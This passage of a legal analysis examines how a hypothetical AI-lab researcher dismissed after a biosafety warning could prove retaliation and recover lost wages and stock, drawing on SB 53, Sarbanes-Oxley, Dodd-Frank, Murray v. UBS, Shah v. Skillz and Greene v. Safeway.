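| Britain | Employees in Britain | Danger to anyone's health or safety, breach of law | Employer, regulator | $0.8m | Yes, if R works there |
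| EU Directive | Workers and contractors in the EU | Breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channel, public authority | $0.8m | Only if the danger is also a breach |

R can often sue under several laws at once but cannot collect the same wages twice. A second claim is useful mainly if the first fails or if the second law offers more, such as Dodd-Frank's double back pay. Single back pay of $0.8 million covers about 9% of R's loss in a dismissal without cause and less than 5% in a dismissal for cause. The laws now in force that would protect R's report as R made it are in California, New York and Britain, and they all provide only single back pay.

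## Proving that the dismissal was retaliation

Suppose the company dismisses R six weeks after the warning about the biological weapon and says the reason is that R copied confidential test results to a personal laptop, which R did. In retaliation cases, the employee has often made a protected report, the employer can cite another reason for the dismissal, and nobody wrote down that the report was the reason. The outcome then depends heavily on what each side has to prove and how strong the proof must be.

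### The two-step test

SB 53's section 1107.1, California's section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley all divide the proof into two steps. First, the employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision, alone or alongside other reasons. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. The employee must also show that the law protected the report and that the employer knew about it.

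If the employee succeeds, the employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (November 2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, said that this standard lies between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the employer must show its account is "highly probable". Under section 1107.1, as FindLaw prints it, the employer's reasons must also be "legitimate" and "independent", which probably rules out a reason that grows out of the report itself, such as annoyance at its tone.

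R's written warning proves that a manager knew, and the six-week gap suggests a connection. The company then has to show what it would have done about the laptop if R had never warned anyone. A policy that allows dismissal for copying files is weak evidence, because it shows only what the company could have done. Records of other researchers it dismissed for the same thing would be much stronger.

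Congress first used this test in 1989, for federal employees. Courts had been requiring them to prove that their report was a "significant" or "predominant" reason for the punishment, which Congress thought too heavy a burden. Anand, Karlan and colleagues, lawyers for a dismissed bank employee, count at least a dozen statutes that now use the two steps (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2025). AWPA would use them too.

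### Harder tests under other laws

The default rule in American law is but-for causation, which requires the employee to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. The report need not be the only cause.

Suppose a jury is sure that R's warning played some part, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed R over the laptop anyway. R loses under the but-for test, having shown only a 40% chance that the warning made the difference, but wins under the two-step test, because a 60% chance is not "highly probable". Juries do not put numbers on such things, and courts have not fixed a percentage for clear and convincing evidence. But the two tests give different results roughly when the employer would probably have acted anyway but can't show it convincingly.

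Courts often combine but-for causation with a procedure from McDonnell Douglas v. Green, a 1973 Supreme Court discrimination case. The employee first presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the dismissal, but does not have to prove that this was its real reason. The employee must then prove that the stated reason is a pretext, a cover for the real one. R would struggle to prove pretext, because R did copy the files and the company may have been sincerely angry about it.

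California's Supreme Court removed that difficulty for claims under section 1102.5 in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, told the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor had instructed him to tint slow-selling paint in shades customers had not ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy back unsold stock. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal trial court applied McDonnell Douglas and ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown a pretext. The appeals court asked California's Supreme Court which test was correct, and the Supreme Court chose the two-step test that the legislature had written into Labor Code section 1102.6 in 2003. An employee can therefore win even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as the report also contributed to the dismissal and the employer can't show that it would have dismissed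 the employee anyway.

SB 53 copies section 1102.6 almost word for word, so courts will probably read it the same way. R's other claims may be harder to prove. For wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, California's standard jury instructions require the protected act to be a "substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal. That standard puts R at a disadvantage, because R needs this claim most if courts decide that section 1107.1 gives no damages. Neither Dodd-Frank nor New York's section 740 contains a contributing-factor clause, so an employee who sues under either law may also have to meet one of the older tests.

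### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray's case against the bank UBS, the leading federal case on the two-step test, lasted fourteen years. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, suggested dismissing or transferring him, and UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint. UBS said he lost his job in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of other jobs, as Wiessner (2025) reports in *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*.

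Murray won $903,300 at trial in 2017. JD Supra's *We Can't Have No Retaliation* breaks this down into $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm. Murray's legal fees and costs were almost twice the award, at about $1.77 million.

In 2022 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility toward the whistleblower. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024 in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (Justia, 2024). It reasoned that Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention such intent, and that the two-step test would make little sense if the employee had to prove hostility at the start. An employer that treats someone worse because of a report breaks the law even if it feels no hostility. The Court gave the example of a manager who thinks the employee would be happier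 in a job without SEC duties. Much the same reasoning would apply to a manager who eases R out of safety work for R's own good.

UBS and several business groups had warned that employers would be liable for innocent decisions. The Court answered that the second step protects employers, who can show that they would have done the same to an identical employee who had reported nothing.

### What later courts did with Murray

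In February 2025, the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again, by two votes to one, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority thought this could let a jury find for Murray because whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed, even if it had not contributed to his own dismissal. They also thought the phrase too broad because a report can affect a dismissal without helping to cause it. For example, a company might consult a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower it had already decided to let go.

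Judge Myrna Pérez dissented and thought no reasonable juror would make either mistake. During deliberations, the jury had asked the trial judge whether "UBS" meant the person with the final say, people who had contributed to the decision, or someone who merely declined to fight for Murray. Pérez took this as proof that the jurors were thinking about why UBS dismissed Murray in particular. Her reading seems more natural. But the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, which made it hard for the majority to treat any error as harmless.

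The judge's reply to the jury also helps R. She told the jurors to consider whether anyone who knew of the protected report had affected the decision because of it. Under that approach, the company could still be liable if a manager who resented R's warning recommended the dismissal to a committee that had never heard of the warning.

Murray's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case again, arguing that eight other federal appeals courts use the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), UBS replied that a contributing factor must have "a share in bringing about" the dismissal. The Court declined the case on November 24, 2025, leaving the disagreement unresolved, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). In February 2026 the trial judge ordered a full retrial, as Jarvis (2026) reports in *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full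 Retrial On Long-Running Case*. The two sides reached a settlement in principle the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026). R works in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The Second Circuit's 2025 ruling does not bind federal courts there, and Ninth Circuit decisions use the broader definition.

Other rulings from 2025 helped employees. In the Ziparo case, supervisors at the railway company CSX pressed a conductor, Cody Ziparo, to record unfinished tasks as complete, and he complained that the pressure was making work unsafe. About a month after his formal complaint, he left a track switch in the wrong position and a train hit it. CSX dismissed him. The error could have derailed a train, but the Second Circuit ruled that the case could go to a jury because CSX had not dismissed most employees who made similar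 errors. It also held that a short enough gap between a complaint and a punishment can by itself be sufficient evidence that the complaint was a contributing factor.

South Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Labor & Employment* (2025) summarises a case in which the federal appeals court for the Carolinas and nearby states took a similar view of a dismissal at Kraft Heinz. The plaintiff had complained about food safety increasingly often in the weeks before the company dismissed him, officially for dishonesty during an investigation into a co-worker's dismissal. The company did not discipline the subordinate of his who had been in charge of that dismissal and had never complained about food safety. The court thought a jury could doubt that dishonesty was the whole explanation.

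Both rulings decided only that a jury should hear the evidence, not that the employer had retaliated. Both employees also had colleagues to compare themselves with. A railway has many conductors who move switches, but an AI company may have only a handful of people who test models for biological weapons risks, and perhaps none of them has copied files to a laptop. Having so few comparable colleagues makes it harder for R to show unequal treatment, and harder for the company to prove its case at the second step, where it needs the stronger evidence.

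### California's 90-day presumption

Another California law, SB 497, makes the employee's first step easier when punishment soon follows the report. Since January 2024, if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the same rule to AWPA.

R has to prove that the report was of a protected kind, that the company dismissed R, and that the report and the dismissal were no more than 90 days apart. Because of the presumption, R does not need an email or a witness to connect them. But the presumption has no effect on damages, so R still has to prove the loss.

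It is less certain how much the company must do in reply, because SB 497 does not specify which of the two kinds of rebuttable presumption in California's Evidence Code it creates. One kind only requires the employer to produce some evidence of another reason. Once the company produces its laptop records, the presumption disappears and R has to prove the connection in the ordinary way, though the jury can still consider the timing. The other kind requires the employer to prove that it did not retaliate. The Code reserves this stronger kind for presumptions that carry out a public policy, and protecting whistleblowers may well qualify. If courts choose the weaker kind, SB 497 adds little to what an employee can already argue from timing.

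The presumption may not cover R's report. It is in Labor Code section 98.6, which protects conduct covered by Chapter 5 of the Code's employment rules. That chapter includes section 1102.5 but not SB 53's whistleblower sections, which contain no presumption of their own. R could probably use the presumption after reporting a breach of law, but not after reporting only a danger. It is also unclear whether the presumption applies in a lawsuit under section 1102.5 itself or only to a claim under section 98.6, which does not have the two-step test.

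An employer that knows the rule can wait until day 91 to dismiss R. R would then have to rely on other evidence, such as a sudden fall in performance ratings after the warning. The EU Whistleblower Directive has no such deadline. Once an employee shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had proper grounds for its action.

### Two disputes at AI companies

Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained about weak safeguards on the chatbot Grok, that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, and that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directions. Kim says Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was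 due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The timing helps Kim, but xAI could argue that if he had raised the same concerns for months and kept his job, something else may have changed in September. It could also argue that a company whose chief wanted safety testing had no reason to punish someone for demanding it. Kim would answer that Ba made the decision.

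It may be harder to show that the law protected his complaints. SB 53 was not in force when he lost his job, so he cannot rely on section 1107.1. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, and alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI can reply that a prediction of future breaches does not count as a report of a breach.

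Kim asks for unspecified money damages, which could include lost equity, though Claims Journal mentions no separate claim for it. He joined xAI in 2024, so if his stock followed the usual four-year schedule, more than half of it had not vested when he left. He sued three days before SpaceX was due to go public.

OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 after she objected to an "adult mode". This dispute differs because the company has given a reason for the dismissal. It accuses her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

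Where the two-step test applies, the researcher would not have to prove that the accusation was false. If the law protected her objections, she could use the timing to argue that they contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In such cases, Sayidali and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

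OpenAI might well have that evidence. Employers have a legal duty to deal with discrimination, and an investigation that began before her objections, led by people who did not know about them, would be a strong defence. The defence would be weaker if the complaint surfaced only after she objected, or if OpenAI had only warned others for similar conduct. The public accounts do not settle any of this, so outsiders have no good basis for taking either side.

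### When the stated reason also cancels stock

Discrimination and misuse of confidential files are typical examples of "cause" in an equity agreement. An employer that dismisses someone for misconduct may therefore both strengthen its defence to the retaliation claim and cancel the employee's vested options. If R's agreement has a clause cancelling vested options on dismissal for cause, the laptop accusation raises R's loss from $9.1 million to $17.1 million. The clause also gives the company a financial reason to attribute a dismissal to misconduct when it might otherwise have called it a reorganisation.

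R can win on the retaliation claim and lose on the options, or the reverse, because each depends on a different question about the laptop. For the retaliation claim, a jury decides whether the company would have dismissed R without the warning. For the options, a court or arbitrator decides whether copying the files met the contract's definition of cause. Some agreements leave that decision to the company's board as long as it acts in good faith, which makes the decision hard to overturn.

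R could therefore win the retaliation claim by proving that the company overlooks file copying by other people, and still face an argument that the contract cancelled the options. R's best reply is that cancelling them was itself retaliation, so the company must also show that it would have cancelled the options of someone who had reported nothing. Conversely, if the company convinces a jury that it would have dismissed R for poor work, R loses the retaliation claim. But poor work is often not "cause", so R may still keep the vested options.

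Misconduct that the company discovers later can also reduce an award. In McKennon v. Nashville Banner (1995), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that such misconduct does not excuse an unlawful dismissal. But if the employer shows that it would have dismissed the employee over the misconduct alone, back pay normally stops on the date the employer learned of it, and the employee does not get the job back. A researcher who copies documents to support a warning therefore risks a smaller award, even if the company finds out only during the lawsuit.

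### What a better chance is worth to R

An easier test increases R's chance of winning and therefore the claim's expected value (the chance of winning multiplied by the award). Suppose, for illustration, that R has a 30% chance under the but-for test and a 50% chance under the two-step test. The table leaves out legal costs, interest and delay.

| What the award covers | Award | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 50% |
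|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $0.8m | $0.24m | $0.40m |
| Wages and RSUs | $9.1m | $2.73m | $4.55m |
| Wages, RSUs and cancelled options | $17.1m | $5.13m | $8.55m |

If the award covers only wages, the easier test adds $160,000 to the value of R's claim. This could raise a settlement, since a company will usually offer more to avoid a case it is likely to lose. But $160,000 is small compared with a loss of at least $9.1 million, and even a certain win would bring R only $0.8 million.

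The easier test is worth much more if the award includes stock. It adds $1.82 million to the claim when the court counts the RSUs, and $3.42 million when it also counts cancelled options. For R, though, what the award covers matters more than the burden of proof. Raising R's chance of winning from 30% to 100% adds $0.56 million if the award covers only wages, while counting the RSUs adds $2.49 million even if the chance stays at 30%.

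## Establishing that lost equity can be recovered

Because R is suing over a dismissal, a court can count the lost stock even if it is not a wage. The court can treat the stock as part of back pay, whatever a state's wage laws call it, or as a separate loss that the dismissal caused, much like the cost of moving to a new city for work. Employers facing claims for lost stock often argue that stock is not a wage, which would matter a great deal if R were suing for unpaid wages.

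Dodd-Frank and AWPA double back pay but not other damages, so R recovers twice the value of the lost stock if it counts as back pay. If it counts as another kind of damages, R recovers its value once, and only if the statute allows such damages.

### Shah v. Skillz

Employers are most likely to cite the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024). Gautam Shah joined Skillz, a mobile gaming company, in 2015 for a salary of $160,000 and 69,487 stock options, which vested over four years and had an exercise price of 34 cents. When Skillz ran into financial trouble in late 2016, he gave up $62,000 a year in salary and bonus for 21,000 more options, which vested as soon as he received them. Either side could end the job at any time. If Skillz dismissed Shah without cause, he would have three months to exercise his vested options, but if it dismissed him for cause, they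 would expire the same day.

In January 2018 Shah asked for a promotion and more pay. He was refusing to sign a letter correcting his paperwork, which had mistakenly given him a two-year vesting schedule. A few days later he forwarded a consultant's confidential report from his work email to his personal account. Skillz searched his email, and the same day a committee that had not spoken to him recommended dismissing him for cause. That afternoon an executive told him the company was taking back all his options, including 60,086 that had vested.

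Shah testified that he had wanted to read the report on his iPad at home because the same executive had criticised him for not reading it. The jury found that Skillz had used "cause" as a pretext to stop him exercising his options, and it rejected the company's defence that he had acted dishonestly. After both sides appealed, his judgment for breach of contract stood at about $6.7 million.

Shah had also sued for retaliation and wrongful termination, which could have brought him punitive damages and attorney's fees. He said Skillz had punished him for asserting his right to his vested benefits, and he accepted that both claims would fail if options were not wages under California's Labor Code. The trial judge ruled that they were not, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Code defines wages as "amounts" for labour that can be fixed or calculated. An option does not fit this definition, because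 nobody can know when it is granted when the holder will exercise it or what the shares will then be worth. The contract claim did not depend on the definition, because Skillz had promised to let Shah exercise his vested options unless it had cause to dismiss him.

### What Shah means for a whistleblower

Shah needed his options to be wages because his retaliation claim was about his right to them, whereas R's claim is about a report of danger. If R's report was protected under section 1102.5, the dismissal was unlawful however the company paid R, and section 1105 preserves R's right to damages without limiting them to wages. Shah's case therefore does not stop R from claiming lost stock as damages. It is a bigger obstacle if R asks the Labor Commissioner for lost wages, or if courts decide that section 1107.1 gives no damages and R has to rely on the wage laws.

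Even in a wage claim, courts may treat RSUs differently from options. The California Court of Appeal distinguished options from restricted stock, which a company issues immediately but can take back until it vests. In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the employer had accepted that restricted stock was a wage, and the California Supreme Court agreed. R's RSUs fall between the two. R does not have to decide when to exercise them, and their value can be calculated from the share price. But R gets no shares, votes or dividends until the RSUs vest, whereas Citigroup's employees could vote and collect dividends from the start.

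R can also make the same contract claim as Shah. If the company dismisses R for cause and cancels the vested options, R can sue for their $8.0 million value without proving retaliation, even if no law protected the report. The facts are similar, since R copied confidential test results to a personal laptop.

R should not rely too heavily on Shah's success, though. An executive at Skillz testified that downloading a confidential file was not by itself grounds for dismissal, and R's employer may have a stricter policy. Skillz also pointed out that its stock plan left the finding of cause to the board. The Court of Appeal did not decide how far a jury should defer to such a finding, reasoning that dishonesty was the only cause Skillz had put forward and that the jury had rejected it. The court also left this part of its opinion unpublished, so California's rules generally prevent R from citing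 it as precedent.

Shah asked to exercise his options at the meeting where Skillz dismissed him. The plan let him do so "upon" his termination date, so the court said in a footnote in the unpublished part of the opinion that Skillz had arguably broken the contract by refusing, even if it had cause to dismiss him. As a precaution, R should make the same request in writing on the day of the dismissal.

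The contract claim probably won't help R recover unvested stock. About 30,400 of Shah's original options had not vested when he left, and neither side's expert included them in the damages. An employee whose contract lets the company dismiss them at any time has no contractual right to stay until the stock vests. To recover the RSUs, R needs a law that makes the dismissal itself unlawful.

### Stock as make-whole relief

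The best federal authority for R is *Greene v. Safeway Stores, Inc.* (2000), an age discrimination case from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five nearby states. Robert Greene joined the supermarket chain Safeway in 1957 and was running its Denver division when the company dismissed him in 1993, at age 52. He had 250,000 vested options with an exercise price of $1, and about as many unvested options.

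Greene had 95 days after leaving to exercise the vested options. He did so, made a paper gain of about $2.16 million, and immediately owed about $850,000 in tax. With no income, he sold the shares within a few months to pay the tax and his living expenses. He testified that he would otherwise have waited until he retired at 55, in November 1995. His expert calculated that waiting would have added more than $3 million to his gain on the vested options, because the share price had risen. The unvested options would also have vested by then and brought him more than $1 million.

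The jury awarded Greene $4.4 million for the stock, along with $600,000 for salary, bonuses and health insurance and $1.7 million for retirement benefits. Safeway objected that it did not control the market price and that Greene had chosen to sell. The Tenth Circuit upheld the award. It held that the options were part of Greene's pay, and that Safeway had taken away his choice of when to exercise them. Without the $4.4 million, he would be worse off than if Safeway had not dismissed him.

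Greene allows compensation for an employee who has to exercise options early and then sell the shares, which could easily happen to R after a dismissal without cause. It also supports recovery of unvested stock, though less directly. The $4.4 million was close to the expert's combined figures for vested and unvested options, but the court did not discuss the unvested options separately.

The age discrimination statute allows "such legal or equitable relief as may be appropriate". Sarbanes-Oxley provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which is at least as broad, so the same reasoning should apply to a whistleblower. The decision does not bind courts in California, but they can follow it.

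There is less authority on recovering lost stock under Sarbanes-Oxley itself. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2015) summarises Van Asdale v. International Game Technology, in which a jury awarded more than $2 million to employees who had reported suspected shareholder fraud. One of them received $955,597, apparently for lost stock options. The company asked for a new trial, arguing that he had not done enough to limit his losses. The employees replied that the jury instructions had defined back pay to include options and that the company had not objected in time. The judge let the award stand in 2011, and the Ninth Circuit later affirmed the judgment.

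This example helps R, but it is a weak precedent. The company had missed its chance to dispute whether options belong in back pay, so the judge did not have to analyse the question. The digest's summaries on compensatory and special damages include no award of stock by the department's own judges.

In Jayaraj v. Pro-Pharmaceuticals (2005), an employee asked for stock options only after a four-day hearing had ended. According to the Department of Labor, the judge struck out the request because the employee could have presented evidence about it at the hearing. R should therefore claim the stock in the first complaint and bring the grant documents and vesting schedule to the hearing.

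### The argument over unvested stock

The company has three main arguments against paying for R's RSUs. It could have ended R's employment at any time, so R had no right to stay until the stock vested. R also agreed in the stock plan that unvested stock would lapse when the job ended. Finally, nobody can know whether R would have stayed for two more years, since R might have resigned or lost the job in a reorganisation.

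The company can cite Schachter for its argument about the agreement. David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay in restricted stock at a 25% discount to the market price. Under the plan, he would lose both the stock and the pay he had given up for it if he resigned or was dismissed for cause within two years. He resigned early and sued for the pay. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, and staying for two years was one of them. R has not met the vesting conditions either.

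But Schachter left voluntarily, and the court stressed that his own actions had caused the loss. It said that under Citigroup's plan, an employee dismissed without cause would have got the pay back. The court connected this to the rule that one party to a contract must not prevent the other from completing it. It also quoted state guidance that an employee dismissed without valid cause may be entitled to at least a pro-rata share of a promised bonus.

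A pro-rata share alone might not be worth much to R. If the RSUs vest in eight equal quarterly instalments, and a court gives R only the part of the current instalment that R had already worked for, R would receive at most 12,500 RSUs, or about $1.04 million. R needs the broader argument that all 100,000 RSUs would have vested if the company had not retaliated.

The best support for that argument is how courts treat wages. R's salary for the next two years was no more guaranteed than the RSUs, since R had not yet earned it and the company could have ended the job at any time. Back pay covers that salary anyway, because an employer who may dismiss someone for any lawful reason still may not dismiss them for a protected report. It is hard to see why the same reasoning should cover R's monthly pay but not the stock R would have received on fixed dates during the same months.

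The plan's forfeiture clause should not change this. R accepts that the RSUs lapsed under the plan, and is claiming compensation for the unlawful act that made them lapse. Some plans also include a clause barring damages for lost awards, even after a wrongful dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley does not let employees waive their rights this way, and AWPA would not either.

As for speculation, labour tribunals routinely work out what would have happened without the retaliation. The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2007) collects decisions under older whistleblower laws. Under those decisions, an employee has to prove the amount of back pay, but "unrealistic exactitude is not required", and any remaining doubt counts against the employer that retaliated.

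In Artrip v. Ebasco Services (1996), the employer wanted to reduce a contract worker's back pay to reflect the chance that he would have been laid off. The Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals within the Labor Department, instead presumed that he would have been the last worker laid off. If R's employer shows that one in five researchers leaves within two years and asks to cut the award by a fifth, R can cite Artrip in response. The comparison isn't exact, because R's employer would be relying on resignations rather than layoffs.

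Barrett v. e-Smart Technologies (2013), a Sarbanes-Oxley decision, shows how a tribunal can treat benefits that depend on a condition. A chief operating officer had cut his own salary from $377,000 to $245,000, with a chance to earn back the difference if the company met performance goals. His employer argued that he had no right to the higher figure. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board used it anyway, because the retaliation had taken away his ability to earn it.

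In Platone v. Atlantic Coast Airlines (2004), by contrast, the judge awarded nothing for a retirement plan that the employee had not worked at the airline long enough to join. The judge reasoned that nobody could know whether she would have joined or how much she would have paid in. R's RSUs are closer to the salary in Barrett because the company has already granted a fixed number of them, and R only has to keep working to receive them.

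### How far ahead the claim reaches

All of R's RSUs would have vested within the two years before judgment. Courts have more difficulty with stock that would have vested after judgment, because they have to predict how long the employee would have stayed. Unless the employee returns to the job, compensation for this stock is a form of front pay.

Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention front pay, but an appeals court allowed it under the statute's make-whole wording, according to the National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Front Pay Award to Corporate Whistleblower Under SOX Act*. Front pay can run until retirement age. The National Law Review's *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Obtains $2.7M in Front Pay* (2016) reports that a jury awarded Julio Perez $1.6 million after the drug company Progenics dismissed him, and the judge then added about $2.7 million in front pay.

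An employee still needs evidence for the period claimed. In a 2013 case, a former chief financial officer asked for five years of front pay, and the judge awarded none because she had no evidence or expert analysis to support that period. A researcher with RSUs that vest after judgment has a stronger claim, because the grant documents state the vesting dates. Evidence that colleagues usually stay until their stock vests would also help.

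A claim for grants that the company never made is harder. Technology companies often give employees new stock each year, but they may not promise to. R's best comparison is Gutierrez v. Regents of the University of California (2002), in which managers set individual pay rises by judgement, not by formula. The Administrative Review Board awarded the employee a 4% rise, which matched the overall increase in the payroll budget. The Board's *Final Decision and Order on Damages* (2001) largely adopted an award to Marvin Hobby, a nuclear manager dismissed in 1990. Hobby received back pay and lost benefits at the midpoint for his grade until he was reinstated more than ten years later. The U.S. Court of Appeals affirmed the decision.

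By the same reasoning, R could claim the yearly grants that the company routinely makes to researchers at R's level. R would have a much weaker claim to a grant that depended on a promotion, or to a special award that only a few colleagues received.

Routine grants would add only part of their value to R's claim. Suppose R would have received $1 million of new RSUs one year after the dismissal, vesting evenly over four years. If judgment came a year after the grant, only $250,000 would have vested, assuming a constant share price. R would have had to keep working after the judgment to earn the other $750,000, and could be earning stock at another company by then.

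The claim stops at the point where R would lawfully have lost the job anyway. If the company proves that it would have dismissed R for a lawful reason after nine months, and the RSUs vest evenly, only 37,500 of them count, worth $3.1 million compared with $8.3 million for the full grant. The claim can also end if the company collapses, which is a real risk for staff at a small AI startup. In Kalkunte v. DVI Financial Services (2009), the Board ended an employee's back pay when her employer went out of business.

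### Would AWPA double the stock?

Gitau and colleagues argue that the law on unvested equity is unsettled, and that AWPA as drafted probably covers it, either as double back pay or as other damages. They are right that there are few clear decisions, but R has a much stronger case for recovering the stock than for doubling it.

"Retaliation Remedies and Lost Equity" cites Shah as a recent sign of the uncertainty, but Shah concerned vested options and a definition in California's wage laws. Greene is more relevant, and the paper's discussion of equity omits it. AWPA would allow compensatory damages and any other appropriate remedy, which is about as broad as the wording in Greene. A court that accepted R's evidence would therefore probably award the value of the RSUs at least once.

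It is much less certain that the court would double them. Greene asked the court to double his $4.4 million too, because the age discrimination statute doubles "amounts owing" when an employer breaks the law wilfully. The trial judge doubled only the pay and benefits he would have received before the trial, which added $810,786. The Tenth Circuit agreed and said the stock award was "more like front pay", even though all the relevant dates had passed by the trial. Safeway could not have known in advance when Greene would have exercised his options, and it calculated that using the share price from two weeks earlier would have cut the award by $842,000.

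AWPA would double back pay "otherwise owed" to the employee, and Dodd-Frank uses the same words. An employer would argue that this phrase means much the same as "amounts owing" and, citing Schachter, that it never owed R unvested stock.

R can answer that RSUs are easier to value than options. The RSUs would have vested on dates in the company's records, and R would not have had to decide when to exercise them. If the court values each instalment at the share price on its vesting date, the company could have calculated the amount owed itself. R can also point to the jury instructions in Van Asdale, which counted even options as back pay. This seems a better argument than Greene had, but it is far from certain to succeed.

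The table shows what R would receive under AWPA after a dismissal without cause, if R proves retaliation and the share price stays at $83.

| How the court treats the RSUs | Doubled wages | RSUs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards nothing for them | $1.6m | $0 | $1.6m |
| Awards their value once, as other damages | $1.6m | $8.3m | $9.9m |
| Counts them as back pay and doubles them | $1.6m | $16.6m | $18.2m |

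R's actual loss is $9.1 million, so R is fully compensated in the second row and receives twice the loss in the third. The second row is the most likely result under the current wording because it follows Greene on both points.

A quick judgment could reduce the amount that is doubled. If a court following Greene decided the case after one year, half of the RSUs would not yet have vested, and the court would treat that half as front pay, which is not doubled. R would receive $8.3 million for the first half and $4.15 million for the second, or about $12.5 million instead of $16.6 million.

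Under current law, a researcher with the same losses could recover $9.9 million by reporting suspected securities fraud to both a manager and the SEC. Dodd-Frank would double the wages, and Sarbanes-Oxley's make-whole wording should cover the RSUs once. Relying on Dodd-Frank alone would be riskier because it does not provide other damages. If the court decided that the RSUs were not back pay, the award could fall from $18.2 million to $1.6 million.

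## Putting a price on lost equity

The awards worked out so far assume that R's shares stay at $83. Share prices move, so a court that compensates R for lost stock has to choose a valuation date, the date whose share price it uses to calculate damages. In Shah v. Skillz, the experts valued the same cancelled options at amounts from $41,032 to about $11.5 million, mainly because they used different dates.

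An expert usually starts by counting the shares the employee would have received, then picks a valuation date and decides when the employee would have sold. The gain is the value of the shares minus the exercise price. The expert then allows for the chance that the employee would have left or the company would have failed, deducts pay from a new job, and adds interest and sometimes an amount for tax. Experts can disagree at every step. In *Mathias v. Jacobs* (2002), a US District Court judge who had already found a breach of a stock option agreement asked both sides how to compute the damages, and they proposed significantly different methods.

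### The three figures in Shah

Skillz dismissed Shah in January 2018, almost three years before it went public. Its expert argued that the loss should be measured on the date of dismissal, using the company's latest 409A valuation, a tax appraisal that tends to be lower than other valuations. That appraisal valued the shares at $1.12 each.

| Vested options | Exercise price | Gain per option at $1.12 | Loss |
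|---|---|---|---|
| 39,086 | $0.34 | $0.78 | $30,487 |
| 14,250 | $0.38 | $0.74 | $10,545 |
| 6,750 | $1.12 | $0 | $0 |
| **60,086** | | | **$41,032** |

Shah received the options in the last two rows in exchange for a pay cut. There was evidence that he gave up about $70,000 in cash for them, but this method values their loss at $10,545.

Shah's expert assumed that Shah would have exercised all his options soon after his dismissal and held the shares until he could sell them publicly. Skillz's lock-up let staff sell 18.9% of their shares on March 23, 2021, when the price was $23.34, and the rest from June 14. The expert assumed that Shah would have sold as much as he could in March and the remainder by the end of June, at an average of $20.01. That gave about $11.5 million.

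Skillz's expert also offered a fallback figure in case the court rejected the dismissal date. He used the average share price from June 14 to September 8, the day before he testified, and arrived at about $6.7 million. This is roughly 42% below Shah's figure for the same options, mostly because the shares fell that summer.

The $6.7 million is about $111 per option, although the shares were trading at around $20 when the lock-up ended. The judges did not explain the gap, but it most likely arose because Skillz had given holders several new shares for each old one by the time it listed. If so, an expert who multiplied the original number of options by the market price would have missed most of the loss.

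### Why the court looked past the dismissal

The trial judge left the valuation date to the jury, which accepted Shah's figure. The judge later conceded that the jurors had needed more guidance and cut the award to the fallback figure, leaving out the options from the pay cut. The California Court of Appeal restored those options and directed a judgment of $6,694,000.

Courts normally measure contract damages by the price on the day of the breach, because the victim can immediately buy replacement shares and so avoid losing any later growth. Shah could not, because Skillz was private and its shares had no readily available market. The judges added that both sides had expected the options to pay off if the company went public. They also thought that using the dismissal date would let a startup take back a former employee's options "with relative impunity", since the options would be worth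 so little then.

Skillz replied that Shah could have sold privately before the listing. The company had arranged some private sales, the first at 96 cents a share in late 2018. But it had not asked the trial court to use those prices, and its witnesses described sales offered to people inside the company without explaining how a former employee could have taken part.

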